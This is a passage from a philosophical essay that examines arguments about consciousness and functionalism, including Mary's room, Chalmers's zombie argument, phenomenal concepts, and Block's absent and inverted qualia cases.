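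He also explains why experience should be an exception. We observe only the structure and function of things outside us, so we have no reason to believe in anything further unless it helps to explain these. But we know about our own experience in another way. This explanation removes the support functionalists hoped to get from the history of science, but it does not establish that an account of the functions leaves something out.

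Dennett denies that experience involves anything beyond functions. He reports that when he examines his own experience, he finds only reactions and abilities, such as his ability to be moved to tears, and that nothing is left if he subtracts the functions. Chalmers answers that this list omits the most obvious items, including the visual field and the felt emotion. Even if the subtraction left nothing, it would not follow that experience consists only of functions. Removing a colour's hue may leave nothing noticeable, but a colour also has brightness and saturation.

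Other functionalists try to explain experience through an intermediate notion such as representation. Conscious states represent the world, and a functional theory seems able to explain representation. Chalmers thinks this argument uses "representation" in two senses. In the first, a system represents a red light whenever it responds appropriately to one. A functional theory can explain that, but the system might still experience nothing. In the second, representing a red light means having an experience as of a red light. Explaining representation in this sense would explain experience, but the functional theory has not done so.

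Chalmers concedes that his arguments assume a kind of consciousness that he distinguishes from any function, and that Dennett disputes this assumption. Chalmers thinks the burden of proof is on Dennett, partly because most people in informal surveys say that something more than the functions needs explaining. Such surveys are evidence of what people find obvious, which could still be false.

### Mary in the black-and-white room

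In 1982, Frank Jackson imagined a scientist, Mary, who has to study the world from a black-and-white room through a black-and-white television monitor. She learns all the physical facts about how people see colours, including all the functional facts. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something about the world and about other people's experience of it. Since she already had all the physical information, he concluded that there must be more to know than the physical facts.

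Her situation has a partial real-life counterpart in Knut Nordby, whom Chalmers mentions. Nordby was a Norwegian scientist who studied the physiology of colour vision but had no cones, the retinal cells that colour vision requires. His knowledge was incomplete, so only the imagined case tests whether complete knowledge would be enough.

Some materialists reply that Mary gains an ability but learns no new fact. She can now recognise red by sight, remember it and imagine it. Similarly, someone who has read everything about cycling gains a skill, but no new fact, when they learn to ride a bicycle.

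But people can know what an experience is like without having these abilities. Someone looking at a paint sample knows what that exact shade looks like, but an hour later may be unable to imagine it or pick it out from similar shades. Mary can also reason with what she has learned. She might think that if seeing red is like this, then her colleagues have been having experiences like this all along. Unlike an ability, that thought is true or false. A defender of this reply could point to another ability, attending to the shade while it is in view, but Mary seems to have that ability only because she is having the experience.

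Another reply grants that Mary gains knowledge but denies that she learns a new fact. Levine credits one version to Terence Horgan, who found "physical information" ambiguous: it can mean information stated in the vocabulary of physics, or information about physical events, however stated. Mary had all the information of the first kind. When she thinks "so this is what red looks like", she may be thinking in a new way about a brain process she had already studied. Materialists have to hold only that everything is physical, not that physics textbooks contain every way of thinking about it.

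This defends materialism better than the appeal to abilities does, because it allows for what Mary seems to discover. But if she could not have worked out what red looks like while in the room, then the functional facts do not entail the facts about experience a priori, even if they necessitate them.

### Three materialist replies

Chalmers sorts materialists by how they respond to the gap. Those he calls type A deny that it exists, because they think that explaining the functions explains everything and that Mary in her room lacks at most an ability. This group includes Lewis, who defines mental states functionally, and those who say consciousness does not exist. Chalmers regards the difference between these two views as mostly verbal, since both accept that people have access to information and can report it, and both deny that people are conscious in any further sense. Type A materialists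 can hold that experience follows from function by reasoning alone, but they have to explain why it seems so obvious that an account of the functions leaves something out.

Type B materialists accept the gap but consider it a gap in our knowledge. They hold that zombies are conceivable but impossible, and that Mary learns an old fact in a new way. Anyone who says that scientists might discover that pain is a functional state, as they discovered that water is H₂O, is probably a type B materialist.

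Chalmers objects that the discovery about water was different. From a complete physical description of the world, Mary could work out which substance fills the lakes and boils at the right temperature, and so deduce that water is H₂O, but she could not deduce that a certain functional state is pain. Type B materialists therefore need an identity that does not follow even from all the physical facts. In other domains, Chalmers says, principles that we cannot derive from anything deeper are fundamental laws, and a law connects two distinct properties. So he would say that experience is distinct from function and tied to it by a law of nature.

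Block does not accept this account of water. According to Brown, in *David Chalmers on Mind and Consciousness*, Block thinks that identities never have explanations. On his view, we adopt them because they help us explain other things, such as why water freezes when it does, and even a perfect reasoner could not have known a priori that water is H₂O. If he is right, the identity of pain with a brain state is less peculiar than Chalmers supposes. Other type B materialists agree that experience is a special case, and try to explain why by studying the concepts we use to think about our experiences. Either way, type B materialists can say that experience could not have been absent, but they cannot explain it the way chemists explain boiling.

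Type C materialists think the gap is real for now but could close. Thomas Nagel suggested that we may be like the earliest Greek philosophers, who could not have understood how matter could be energy. Colin McGinn thought that a solution exists but human minds may be unable to grasp it.

Chalmers doubts that attributing the gap to our ignorance is a separate position. If future thinkers see that the functions were all that needed explaining, then type-A materialism was right. If they discover only more structure and function, we can ask again why experience accompanies it. If they add something to physics that is neither structure nor function, they will have moved towards a view on which experience, or something underlying it, is a basic feature of the world. This reasoning assumes that physics as we understand it describes only structure, and that experience is not structural. Someone who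 doubts either assumption, as Stoljar does, can still attribute the gap to our ignorance.

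## Zombies: from what can be conceived to what is possible

Levine left open whether a world physically like ours could have lacked experience. Chalmers thinks it could have, and he thinks we can show this by working out what is conceivable. His test case is the zombie, a being physically identical to a conscious person but without experience.

Chalmers, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, uses P for all the microphysical truths about the universe and Q for some truth about experience, such as the truth that someone is conscious. He then argues:

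1. P without Q is conceivable.
2. If P without Q is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible.
3. If P without Q is metaphysically possible, materialism is false.
4. So materialism is false.

Few philosophers dispute the third premise. If P could have held without Q, then in Kripke's image, God would have had to do more than fix the physical facts to make Q true. The premise needs one refinement, because materialists can allow that another possible world has all our particles and also some conscious ghosts. If Q were the truth that no ghosts are conscious, P could hold without Q even if materialism were true of our world. Chalmers therefore either chooses as Q a truth that some experience is present, or adds to P that the world contains nothing beyond what P requires.

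It would be enough for the argument if someone's physical duplicate saw, for a moment, a slightly different shade at one point in the background. The duplicate doesn't have to lack experience altogether.

### Physical truths and functional truths

Suppose we replace P with F, which stands for all the functional truths. If F without Q is possible, then function does not metaphysically necessitate experience. Materialism may still be true, because it only rules out physical duplicates that lack experience. Someone who thinks pain is C-fibre firing can say that a duplicate with silicon chips for neurons would fill every functional role but feel no pain, because it has no C-fibres. They can still deny that a duplicate with firing C-fibres could be without pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies*, plenty of physicalists accept that merely functional duplicates might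 lack experience.

The physical truths presumably determine how the parts of a brain affect one another, so every physical zombie is also a functional zombie, but not every functional zombie is a physical one. It therefore takes less to refute the claim that function necessitates experience than to refute materialism.

Chalmers also uses functional zombies to make physical ones seem conceivable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a case in which tiny people with phones take over the work of someone's neurons. Many readers think it is an open question whether the resulting system would be conscious. If we can conceive that it is not, Chalmers asks why putting the neurons back should make the absence of experience inconceivable. A materialist may answer that experience depends on neurons, but that is a claim about what is possible rather than what is conceivable, and nothing in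 our concept of a neuron seems to guarantee experience.

### Is there a hidden contradiction?

People can fail to notice a contradiction. Someone who has never seen the proof might suppose that pi is a fraction of two whole numbers, though it cannot be. Chalmers therefore calls a claim "conceivable" only if even a perfect reasoner could not rule it out by reasoning alone.

Chalmers argues that zombies meet this standard partly because he has found no contradiction in the idea, but he also gives a reason to think there is none. Deriving a contradiction would require a link between the concepts in P and the concept of experience. He thinks physical concepts concern only structure and change, and that the only serious candidate for a link is a functional definition of experience. The first premise is therefore only as strong as the case against such definitions. Lewis, who defined experiences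 by their causes and effects, could reject that premise at once, and Chalmers would need separate grounds for rejecting Lewis's definitions.

Some critics object that we are not perfect reasoners, so we cannot know what a perfect reasoner would find. Chalmers replies that we sometimes can. For example, we know that nobody, however clever, could work out by pure thought that there is a table in this room. This is true, but people agree about what "table" means, whereas the dispute over zombies is partly about what the concept of experience includes.

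Dennett, who denies that experience involves anything beyond functions, thinks that people who claim to conceive of zombies have not imagined them thoroughly enough. This objection will persuade only someone who already accepts his account of consciousness.

Robert Kirk looked for a contradiction without starting from a functional definition. In 1974 he had argued that zombies are possible, but he later changed his mind. Kirk, in *Zapping the Zombies*, considers a world in which every physical effect has a physical cause, and in which people consist of bodies plus non-physical properties that make them conscious. He calls these properties "e-qualia". The body causes them, but they have no physical effects. His argument runs as follows:

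1. Anyone who can conceive of zombies can conceive of this world, since e-qualia are what a zombie would need in order to be conscious.
2. The people in this world can attend to their experiences and compare them.
3. Attending and comparing involve storing and retrieving information, so they require some changes to cause others.
4. E-qualia cause nothing, so the body must do this work.
5. Nothing in the body's processing makes it about the e-qualia.
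6. So these people both can and cannot compare their experiences, and the idea of zombies is incoherent.

Kirk supports the fifth step with a story about his zombie twin, Zob. The laws of Zob's world change, and the processes in his visual system start to produce moving coloured pictures on the soles of his feet. The pictures match Kirk's own visual experiences in every detail, but Zob never notices them, and nobody would say that his thoughts were about them. If the same processes produced e-qualia instead, these would also match the processes and have no effect on them, so Kirk sees no reason why Zob's thoughts should be about them either. E-qualia would be even harder for Zob to access, because they are invisible and non-physical, whereas he could have seen the pictures by looking at his feet.

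In his article, Kirk assumes the first step without fully arguing for it. As Sepetyi explains in *Robert Kirk's Attempted Intellectual Filicide*, Kirk defends it by claiming that if a zombie world is conceivable, so is its transformation into a world that fits the incoherent description. A dualist who believes experiences affect the body cannot simply dismiss this claim, since Kirk needs the world of inert e-qualia only to be conceivable.

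Chalmers rejects the fifth step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks people are "acquainted" with their experiences, and that the mere presence of an experience in the right physical context can make a thought be about it. Zob has no such relation to the pictures on his feet. Kirk's story is convincing evidence that a thing can match our thoughts, and be an effect of the same processes, without our thoughts being about it. But the story reveals a contradiction only if nothing else could connect our thoughts to our experiences. Dualists ought to say more about acquaintance with something that has no effects, because the relation is obscure, but it need not be contradictory.

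### Water that is not H₂O

Type B materialists usually accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. They can cite water as a precedent. People could once coherently suppose that water was not H₂O, but on Kripke's view it could not have been anything else.

Chalmers replies with what philosophers call two-dimensional semantics, which assigns each sentence two sets of truth values across possible worlds. Imagine a world like ours, except that the clear liquid people drink from the lakes is some other compound, XYZ. We can use this world to ask two questions about the sentence "Water is not H₂O":

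- Suppose our own world turns out to be like this. Then the chemists were wrong, and we should conclude that water is XYZ. The sentence is true.
- Suppose our lakes contain H₂O, as they do, and the XYZ world is only a way things could have been. Then we should say that its lakes contain something that resembles water. The sentence is false of that world, because water is still H₂O.

Chalmers calls the first approach considering a world "as actual" and the second considering it "as counterfactual". The sentence "The liquid in the lakes is not H₂O" is true of the XYZ world on both approaches, because it picks out the liquid by its location rather than by what "water" refers to in our world.

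Someone who conceives of water that is not H₂O is imagining a real possibility, the XYZ world, and is wrong only to describe it as a world where water is not H₂O. Chalmers thinks Kripke's other examples, such as heat and molecular motion, work the same way. He therefore proposes a more careful link between conceivability and possibility, on which any sentence that is conceivable in the strict sense is true of some possible world considered as actual.

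If zombies are conceivable, then "P and not Q" is true of some possible world considered as actual. But materialists claim only that no world fits this description when considered as counterfactual. Chalmers has to show that a world that fits the description when considered as actual also fits it when considered as counterfactual.

Chalmers thinks that for Q, the claim about consciousness, it makes no difference whether we treat a world as actual or as an alternative to ours, because, as Kripke argued, anything that feels like pain is pain. P, the physical description, is harder because physicists identify mass by its role, such as resisting acceleration. Suppose that another property plays that role in another world. If our world turned out to be like that one, that property would be mass. But if we treat that world as an alternative to ours, it arguably contains no mass, only something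 we might call "schmass".

A world of zombies might therefore share the structure of our physics but have different underlying properties. Perhaps the underlying properties in our world give us experience. This view is called Russellian monism, after Bertrand Russell. Chalmers accepts that his argument does not exclude it, so he concludes that either materialism is false or Russellian monism is true.

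That loophole does not help someone who thinks function alone is enough for experience. If F specifies only parts, states and dependencies, as the rules for the detector of sustained inputs did, it leaves open which properties fill the roles. A world that fits F when considered as actual therefore also fits F when considered as counterfactual. So if functional zombies are conceivable and Chalmers's link holds, they are possible. Russellian monists can agree, because on their view experience depends on what fills the roles.

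A type B materialist can still reject the link between what can be conceived and what is possible. On this view, "if P, then Q" is true in every possible world, even when that world is considered as actual, though reasoning alone cannot establish it. Chalmers calls such truths "strong necessities" and doubts that there are any. The hardest cases for him are mathematical truths that nobody could ever know, if there are any. But he thinks we can clearly imagine a zombie and cannot clearly imagine one of these truths being false.

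Other candidates come from theology and physics. Some theists hold that God exists necessarily, though no reasoning can establish this. Some philosophers think that the fundamental laws of nature could not have been different, and that even similar properties could not have obeyed other laws. Chalmers rejects both views and adds that they would not help materialists. If God exists in every possible world, God exists in every world where the physical truths hold, but that does not make God physical.

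This is a good defence of the argument against materialism, but it does not apply to the question about function. If laws connect function with experience, and those laws could not have been different, then functional zombies would be impossible even if experience were something more than function.

### The mirror argument

Materialists can also try to turn Chalmers's link against him. Frankish (2007), in *The anti-zombie argument*, defines an anti-zombie as a physical duplicate of a conscious person that has the same experiences but no non-physical properties. It lives in a world that duplicates ours physically and contains nothing else. Frankish argues:

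1. Anti-zombies are conceivable.
2. If anti-zombies are conceivable, they are possible.
3. If anti-zombies are possible, consciousness is physical.
4. So consciousness is physical.

The third premise holds because the physical facts in an anti-zombie's world are enough for experience, and our world has the same physical facts. Anti-zombies and zombies cannot both be possible, since a purely physical copy of our world either contains experience or does not. If both are conceivable, then something conceivable is impossible, and neither argument works.

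Peter Marton and Scott Sturgeon had given earlier versions of Frankish's argument, in which we conceive that P necessitates Q. Chalmers replied that this is not clearly conceivable, since many people find it very hard to imagine that consciousness is a physical process. Discussing a similar argument about God, he also noted that conceiving of a necessity means conceiving of all possible worlds. Frankish asks us to conceive of only one world, where experiences are physical processes. He also denies that the difficulty of imagining this matters. It is much harder to imagine that Ronald Reagan and Freddie Mercury were the same person than that they were two people, but reasoning alone cannot rule out either.

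Chalmers could argue that because zombies are conceivable, anti-zombies are not. But Frankish could equally argue the reverse. To break the tie, Chalmers would need a separate reason to think anti-zombies are incoherent. If that reason were enough to refute physicalism, the zombie argument would add nothing to it.

This is a serious problem for anyone whose main evidence against materialism is that zombies seem conceivable. It matters less to someone who already accepts Chalmers's explanatory argument, which holds that physics describes only structure and function and that experience is neither. That person's case against materialism rests on the explanatory argument, and zombies only illustrate it.

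Someone who fully accepted Frankish's argument could conclude that the physical structure of our world is enough for experience. But that structure is much more detailed than a brain's functional organisation, so it would not follow that a silicon duplicate of the brain is conscious.

### Phenomenal concepts

Materialists who think zombies are conceivable but impossible should explain why we can conceive of them. Many say we can because of our phenomenal concepts, which we use to think of experiences in terms of what they are like. Chalmers (2006) describes several versions of this "phenomenal concept strategy" in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*.

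Brian Loar compared phenomenal concepts with the concept of a kind of cactus that someone can recognise as "one of those" without knowing any botany. A botanist may have a theoretical concept of the same kind, and nobody could discover by reflection alone that the two concepts refer to the same plants. People recognise the cactus through an experience it causes, whereas Loar thought that phenomenal concepts pick out an experience directly, by how it feels.

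In *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, Carruthers and Veillet call phenomenal concepts "purely recognitional". Our concept of red is linked to other concepts, such as surface and normal lighting, so we may stop calling a wall red when we notice a red lamp. They say phenomenal concepts have no such links. David Papineau compared phenomenal concepts to quotation marks. On his account, a person thinks of an experience by having it, or imagining it, as part of the thought. The thought has the form "that state: ___", and the experience fills the blank.

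If phenomenal concepts are isolated in this way, we should expect zombies to be conceivable. However much we learn about a being's neurons or functional organisation, we can still think "this feeling might be absent" without contradicting ourselves. Mary could not work out what red looks like because she could not form the concept she needed until she saw something red. Carruthers (2001) argued in *Consciousness* that such a gap between concepts need not make the properties they pick out inexplicable.

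But an explanation of why we can conceive of something does not show that it is impossible. As Chalmers points out, we may conceive of colours and shapes by different mental processes, but nobody infers from this that red squares are impossible. He also thinks Loar's account removes the usual explanation of how two concepts can refer to one thing. The cactus concept refers to the botanist's species because plants of that species cause the experience by which people recognise them. If a phenomenal concept refers without such an intermediary, Loar still has to explain why it refers to a physical state.

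Chalmers's more general objection is a dilemma. Let C be whatever special features phenomenal concepts are supposed to have. Either we can conceive of a zombie without C or we cannot.

- If we can, then the physical facts do not explain C, for the same reason that they do not explain experience. Materialists have a new gap where the old one was.
- If we cannot, then zombies have C. But zombies do not share our knowledge of experience, so C does not explain our situation.

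To support the last claim, Chalmers imagines Zombie Mary leaving her black-and-white room. She can now sort red things by sight, and perhaps she can think "I am in this state now". But he thinks she learns nothing comparable to what Mary learns, because there is nothing it is like for her to see red.

Some materialists, including John Perry, hold that phenomenal concepts resemble "I" and "now". They could say that Mary learns only that she is in this state now. Chalmers answers that this kind of ignorance depends on one's point of view. I may not know that it is 3 a.m., but a later historian with a complete physical record isn't missing any corresponding fact. But someone with complete physical knowledge might still not know what seeing red is like for Mary.

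Papineau's account faces the same dilemma. Suppose an engineer builds a system that can include one of its own internal states in a thought. If the engineer replaces that state with another that has the same role, the design gives us no reason to expect the system to know the difference. If we stipulate that the included state is an experience, the system might well know what that experience is like, but we would have assumed experience instead of explaining it.

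Carruthers and Veillet reply that zombies can share our situation. They describe phenomenal concepts from the outside, as isolated concepts that a person applies in response to certain perceptual states, and zombies have such concepts too. They compare us and our zombie twins with Oscar, who lives on Earth, and Twin Oscar, whose planet has XYZ in its lakes. When each says "Water is refreshing", both speak truly, but about different liquids. Similarly, a zombie who says "I am phenomenally conscious" may speak truly about a "schmenomenal" state, which does in the zombie what experience does in us. Mary and Zombie Mary then gain the same amount of knowledge, but about different things.

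Chalmers anticipated this reply. He says that the zombie we conceive of has a far poorer inner life than ours, not one with something different but equally worth knowing about. He thinks that if two zombies argued over whether anyone was phenomenally conscious, the one who denied it would be right.

The same disagreement affects another objection to the zombie argument. Balog (1999), in *Conceivability, Possibility and the Mind-Body Problem*, grants that zombies are conceivable but argues that they could also use Chalmers's argument. Materialism is true in their world, so their argument must be unsound, and Balog infers that ours is too. Chalmers answers that their argument, unlike ours, depends on the false premise that someone is phenomenally conscious. If their words refer to schmenomenal states, as Carruthers and Veillet suggest, their premise is true and this answer fails.

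Carruthers and Veillet then consider what a zombie could conceive. Zombie Chalmers can use an isolated concept to think of a being physically like himself that lacks "this", so he can conceive of his own zombie twin. He has no experiences to explain this ability, but his isolated concepts do explain it. Since Chalmers has the same kind of concepts and reasons in the same way, Carruthers and Veillet conclude that his concepts also explain his ability to conceive of zombies.

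This reply seems strong as an answer to the zombie argument, where the fact to explain is that nobody can reason from P to Q. Chalmers grants that isolated concepts might explain why people cannot infer their beliefs about experience from their physical beliefs. He objects that the strategy must also explain our knowledge, which requires those beliefs to be true. Carruthers and Veillet answer that he is in effect asking them to explain experience itself, which they never promised to do. Their reply is less satisfying about Mary, who seems to learn what an experience is like, not merely to acquire a belief she could not have inferred.

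Chalmers thinks type B materialists would do best to accept the first half of his dilemma. They can take it as basic that phenomenal properties are identical to physical or functional ones, and that the special features of phenomenal concepts are too. This position is consistent, but they would need other reasons to believe in the identities.

Phenomenal concepts leave open whether experience is identical to a functional state or a neural one. A concept with no links to any others is as isolated from the concept of a functional role as it is from the concept of a neuron. On Papineau's account, a phenomenal concept works like quotation marks around an experience, and the state inside them could be functional or neural. So a materialist can use phenomenal concepts to defend the view that pain is C-fibre firing, and still hold that a silicon duplicate of a person would feel nothing.

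## Absent and inverted qualia: duplicates made of other materials

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block tried to give a reason for thinking that a functional duplicate could lack experience. In his examples, people carry out the duplicate's internal functions.

Ned Block asks readers to imagine a body that looks like theirs from the outside but has a hollow head. Inside the head, nerves from the sense organs switch on lights, and buttons set off the nerves that move the muscles. A card on the wall shows a letter for the system's current state. The head also holds many little men, each of whom knows one rule from the machine table that describes the reader. One man's only task is to press button 191 and change the card to M whenever the card shows G and light 17 comes on. Together, the men carry out the whole table.

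In Block's larger version, the government of China agrees to realise a human mind for an hour. About a billion citizens replace the little men. Each has a two-way radio linking them to other citizens and to an artificial body, and satellites display the state letters overhead. An hour is long enough because a table specifies what a system would do for each input and state, whether or not that input ever arrives. The population would probably respond very slowly, but Block doubts that this matters, since we might meet intelligent beings whose conversations we could follow only in time-lapse films. His argument also requires only that such a system be metaphysically possible, so he can suppose that it works at normal speed.

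Each letter on the card stands for a total state of the person, so the population uses one card in place of a brain's billions of interacting neurons. The population shares the person's machine table but not the neural organisation that Chalmers requires of a functional duplicate. Someone who thinks that only this finer organisation suffices for experience can therefore consistently deny that the population is conscious. It is harder for them to deny that the system formed by the tiny people with phones is conscious, because those people take over the work of individual neurons.

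Block's Absent Qualia Argument runs as follows:

1. If machine functionalism is true, having a headache is being in a certain state of the table.
2. The population can be in that state.
3. There is nothing it is like to be the population, so it has no headache.
4. So having a headache is not being in that state, and machine functionalism is false.

Block claimed at first only that the third premise is plausible enough to cast doubt on functionalism.

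The population may seem unfeeling only because its parts have minds of their own, which is also why Putnam's rule against swarms of bees would exclude it. Block answers with a story about people smaller than electrons, who fly tiny spaceships in formations that behave exactly like our atoms. A colonist who ate food grown from this matter would, after a few years, consist mostly of spaceships. Block thinks the colonist would feel pain as before, because the synapses would still work the same way. He suggests that we doubt the population's experience because its psychology and physiology both differ from ours.

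### Is a brain a likelier home for experience?

If we doubt that a population could feel anything because it seems the wrong sort of thing, we should apparently doubt that brains can too, since a lump of grey tissue doesn't look like something that could feel pain either.

Block replies that we know brains can have experiences because we have both brains and experiences. We have no such knowledge about populations. This removes the doubt about brains, but it also shows that our sense of what could have experiences is a poor guide, since anyone who had only seen brains from the outside would have judged that they couldn't. So the third premise needs better support than the oddity of the population.

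Block adds that the population's groans are not evidence of pain, because the best explanation for them is that its designers made it groan as we do. This is a good reply to someone who infers pain from the groans. But the designers produced the groans by copying our organisation, and functionalists think that copying it also produces the pain.

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* reports that some functionalists say we should not deny a good friend's intelligence if we discover little men in the friend's head, since the friend's actual and potential behaviour would be the same. Block replies by describing a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and looks up each reply. It would talk like an intelligent person but, he says, have the intelligence of a toaster. This shows that behaviour is not enough for intelligence. A functionalist can agree and still defend the friend's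 intelligence, because the little men reproduce the transitions between internal states as well as the behaviour.

In *Introduction*, their survey of Block's work, Pautz and Stoljar report that he holds that the population would have beliefs and intelligence but should be regarded as having no experience. This combination is somewhat awkward because the population initially seems to lack thoughts as well as feelings. Block lets a theory overrule that impression about thought. If psychologists can explain remembering as storing and retrieving information, then a system that does this remembers. He thinks no comparable theory exists for experience, so his case depends less on the population than on the explanatory gap. Levine notes that some functionalists responded to such examples by returning to the view that experiences are physical states, because functional descriptions seemed too abstract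 to capture them.

### Could a duplicate without pain believe it was in pain?

Shoemaker (1975), in *Functionalism and Qualia*, argued that absent qualia are impossible. Pain makes people wince, but it also makes them believe that they are in a state that feels a certain way. Any state that plays the whole role of pain must cause that belief too. His argument can be set out in six steps:

1. Suppose that a state without any feeling could have all the causes and effects of pain.
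2. Someone in that state would wince, complain and sincerely believe that they were in pain.
3. So the presence or absence of the feeling would make no difference to what people do or believe.
4. Nobody can know about a feature of their mental states that makes no such difference.
5. But we do know that our pains feel like something.
6. So a state without any feeling could not have all the causes and effects of pain.

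A brain scan would not help, because scientists would first have to trust people's introspection to learn which brain states go with feelings. If introspection is good enough evidence in our case, Shoemaker sees no reason to reject it in the duplicate's. He also finds it absurd that when people say how they feel, they could be talking about something nobody can know.

Block (1980), in *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?*, rejected the third step. He used the term "ersatz pain" for a state that has the role of pain but no feeling. As with the water in his hydraulic computer, or the spring in a mousetrap, the feeling could do something in us even if another system worked without it. Block distinguishes two claims that Shoemaker's wording runs together:

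- A person's own pain could lose its feeling and still have the same effects.
- Some other state, perhaps in a very different system, could have the same effects as pain without the feeling.

If the first claim were true, feelings would be like the colour of the wires in a computer that nobody can open. The colour makes no difference to how the computer works, so nobody could find out what it is. Block accepts that such feelings would be unknowable, but his argument does not depend on them. The claim about some other state is enough to refute functionalism, because pain cannot be a functional state if that state can occur without pain.

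Shoemaker could try to derive his conclusion from the weaker claim by strengthening the fourth step. He would have to say that nobody can know about a feature if some other state could have the same effects without it. Block thinks this begs the question. It also seems wrong about mousetraps, since we know that some have springs even though a trap without one could have the same effects.

But we know which kind of trap it was because we can look inside. Someone in the next room who hears only the snap cannot tell. Introspection may be similar, because an ersatz pain would produce the same beliefs as a real one. A defender of Shoemaker can therefore grant that our feelings cause our beliefs about them and still ask how we know that real feelings caused those beliefs.

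Shoemaker stood by his conclusion in a 1981 reply, *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*. He agreed with Block that functionalism would fail as a general philosophy of mind if a state without feeling could be functionally equivalent to pain.

Macpherson (2010), in *A Disjunctive Theory of Introspection*, compares the problem with scepticism about perception. Although a hallucination might convince me that I am seeing a tomato, many philosophers think I can still know there is a tomato in front of me, as long as perception is generally reliable or I could not easily have been wrong. Macpherson finds this answer unsatisfying for experience, because it makes my knowledge of my own mind depend on conditions I may know nothing about. She thinks I could know that I had experiences even if everyone else on Earth were a zombie who wrongly believed they had them too. On her view, introspecting a real experience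 differs in kind from merely seeming to introspect one. A person in pain has the pain itself as evidence, which a zombie lacks however convinced it is that it is in pain.

Shoemaker's argument therefore depends on the fourth step and on what knowledge requires. Block can explain how we know about our pains if a feeling only has to help cause the belief about it, but not if we must also be able to rule out every other state that could have produced the same belief. That stricter requirement would eliminate most perceptual knowledge too, and I see no argument for applying it only to introspection.

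So Shoemaker has not shown that absent qualia are impossible. His argument works better against anyone who thinks feelings have no effects. Block's reply works because something else in the population does the job that feeling does in us. A physical zombie has exactly the same physical parts as its conscious twin, so people who think zombies are possible cannot use his reply as it stands.

### Red and green

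Duplicates might also have experiences that differ from ours. Suppose two people both call ripe tomatoes "red" and group them with strawberries, but tomatoes look to one of them the way grass looks to the other. John Locke described a similar case in the seventeenth century in which a violet looks to one man the way a marigold looks to another. Both men would use "blue" and "yellow" correctly, and neither would ever discover that their experiences differed.

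Block imagines identical twins, one of whom receives colour-inverting lenses at birth. They grow up normally and are functionally equivalent by age 21, yet it seems that fire hydrants may look to one the way grass looks to the other. He notes that beliefs are hard to invert this way, because if one twin believed that p was true and q false, and the other believed the reverse, some situation would presumably lead them to act differently.

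Shoemaker accepts that colour experience could be inverted, but denies that it could be absent. He thinks inversion makes sense because someone whose colour experience changed would notice and could tell us. Even an animal could give evidence. If it had learned to respond to red things, it might start responding to green ones and be surprised when no reward came.

He supports this with the case of George, whose experience of colour changes in three stages. Shoemaker divides the spectrum into six segments, A to F. One day George reports that A and F have changed places and turned upside down. He also begins to confuse some shades that he used to distinguish easily, and to distinguish others that he used to confuse. Later the same thing happens to B and E, and then to C and D. After the last change, George's judgments of similarity match everyone else's again, but every colour looks to him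 as its opposite once did. His behaviour supports his reports at each stage, so Shoemaker thinks we would have to believe him.

If one person's colours can change like this, it seems that two people's could differ from birth. Block (1995), in *Qualia*, gives a version with four stages:

1. You have normal colour vision.
2. Surgeons insert devices that invert your colours, and tomatoes look green to you.
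3. You adapt and call tomatoes "red" without thinking, but you remember that they used to look different.
4. You forget that they ever looked different.

You now function as you did at the start, but your colours are arguably still inverted. Block considers the third stage the most vulnerable, because a functionalist can doubt that tomatoes would go on looking green while you adapted. *Functionalism and inverted spectra* treats this as an empirical prediction that, if functionalism is true, the original experiences should return once all the old causes and effects have. This would be hard to test. As long as you say that tomatoes look different from before, a functionalist can answer that you have not fully adapted, and once you stop saying so, your testimony is no longer evidence that the inversion persists.

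Block's Inverted Earth case also involves no such adaptation. On Inverted Earth, the sky is yellow, grass is red, and people use colour words in reverse. Kidnappers take you there while you are asleep and fit you with inverting lenses, so you notice no difference when you wake. Block argues that after many years your word "blue" would mean yellow, as it does for the locals, but the sky would look the same to you as it always had. If so, the quality of an experience does not depend on which outside objects it is related to. But functional organisation in Chalmers's sense does not include outside objects, so it could stay the same throughout your stay, as your experience does. The case therefore does not show that either can change without the other.

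### Whether there is experience, and which

Shoemaker concedes that nobody can define a particular quality, such as the way red looks to him, by its causal role, because another quality could have played that role. He thinks we can still define similarity between experiences. Two experiences are similar if they tend to make the person having them believe that the things seen are similar. He hopes to use this relation to define the whole class of states that have some quality or other.

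He can then say that seeing something blue requires whatever quality blue things normally produce in the perceiver at the time. He can use the same device to defend his argument against absent qualia. The argument needs the belief that one is in a state with some quality or other, and that belief can be defined functionally, even though the belief "I feel like *this*" may not be if "this" refers to a particular quality.

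If Shoemaker is right, a full functional description of someone looking at a tomato settles that they are having an experience and that it is more like seeing a strawberry than seeing a cucumber, but not what the tomato looks like to them. Function would necessitate that there is experience and how experiences resemble one another, but not which experiences they are. This would refute the claim that function necessitates every truth about experience, though laws of nature could still tie each quality to a particular organisation.

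This position is uncomfortable for a functionalist. If something other than function determines which quality a state has, we may naturally wonder whether a state could lack it and so have no quality at all. Shoemaker suspects that this thought led Block and Jerry Fodor from inverted to absent qualia. His argument about knowledge is meant to block that move, but it succeeds only if knowledge requires as much as he needs it to.

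The possibility of inversion adds little for people who already accept that zombies are possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* notes that anyone who infers the possibility of inversion from its coherence could apply the same reasoning to a duplicate with no experience, which is a simpler case.

### Is colour space too lopsided?

Some philosophers object that any swap of human colours would show up in behaviour. Colours vary in lightness and saturation as well as hue, and their arrangement is uneven. For example, the most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues. Someone who had red swapped with green and blue swapped with yellow would say that the most vivid blues were lighter. They would also be unable to tell apart some bluish reds that other people can, because people can distinguish fewer shades between yellow and green than between blue and red.

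Swapping only red and green avoids the problem about lightness, but the uneven spacing of shades would probably still make the swap detectable. Pale red also seems to be a colour of its own, pink, while pale green does not. Others have objected that red is warm and green is cool, but Block replies that these qualities could be swapped too.

Real differences in colour vision are not examples of functional duplicates with different experiences. In an experiment with 50 people, the wavelength that looked pure green, neither bluish nor yellowish, ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres. The same light can therefore look pure green to one person and bluish to another. But the two people also differ in what they say and how they match colours, so they are not functional duplicates.

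The objection makes it doubtful that two otherwise normal people could have undetectably inverted colours. But functionalists who say that function necessitates the quality of experience must rule out such inversion in every possible creature. Shoemaker points to creatures that see only in black, white and grey, whose shades might be easier to reverse. Block imagines people much like us whose colours are more evenly arranged, and doubts that functionalists would want a theory that was true of our colour experiences but not of theirs.

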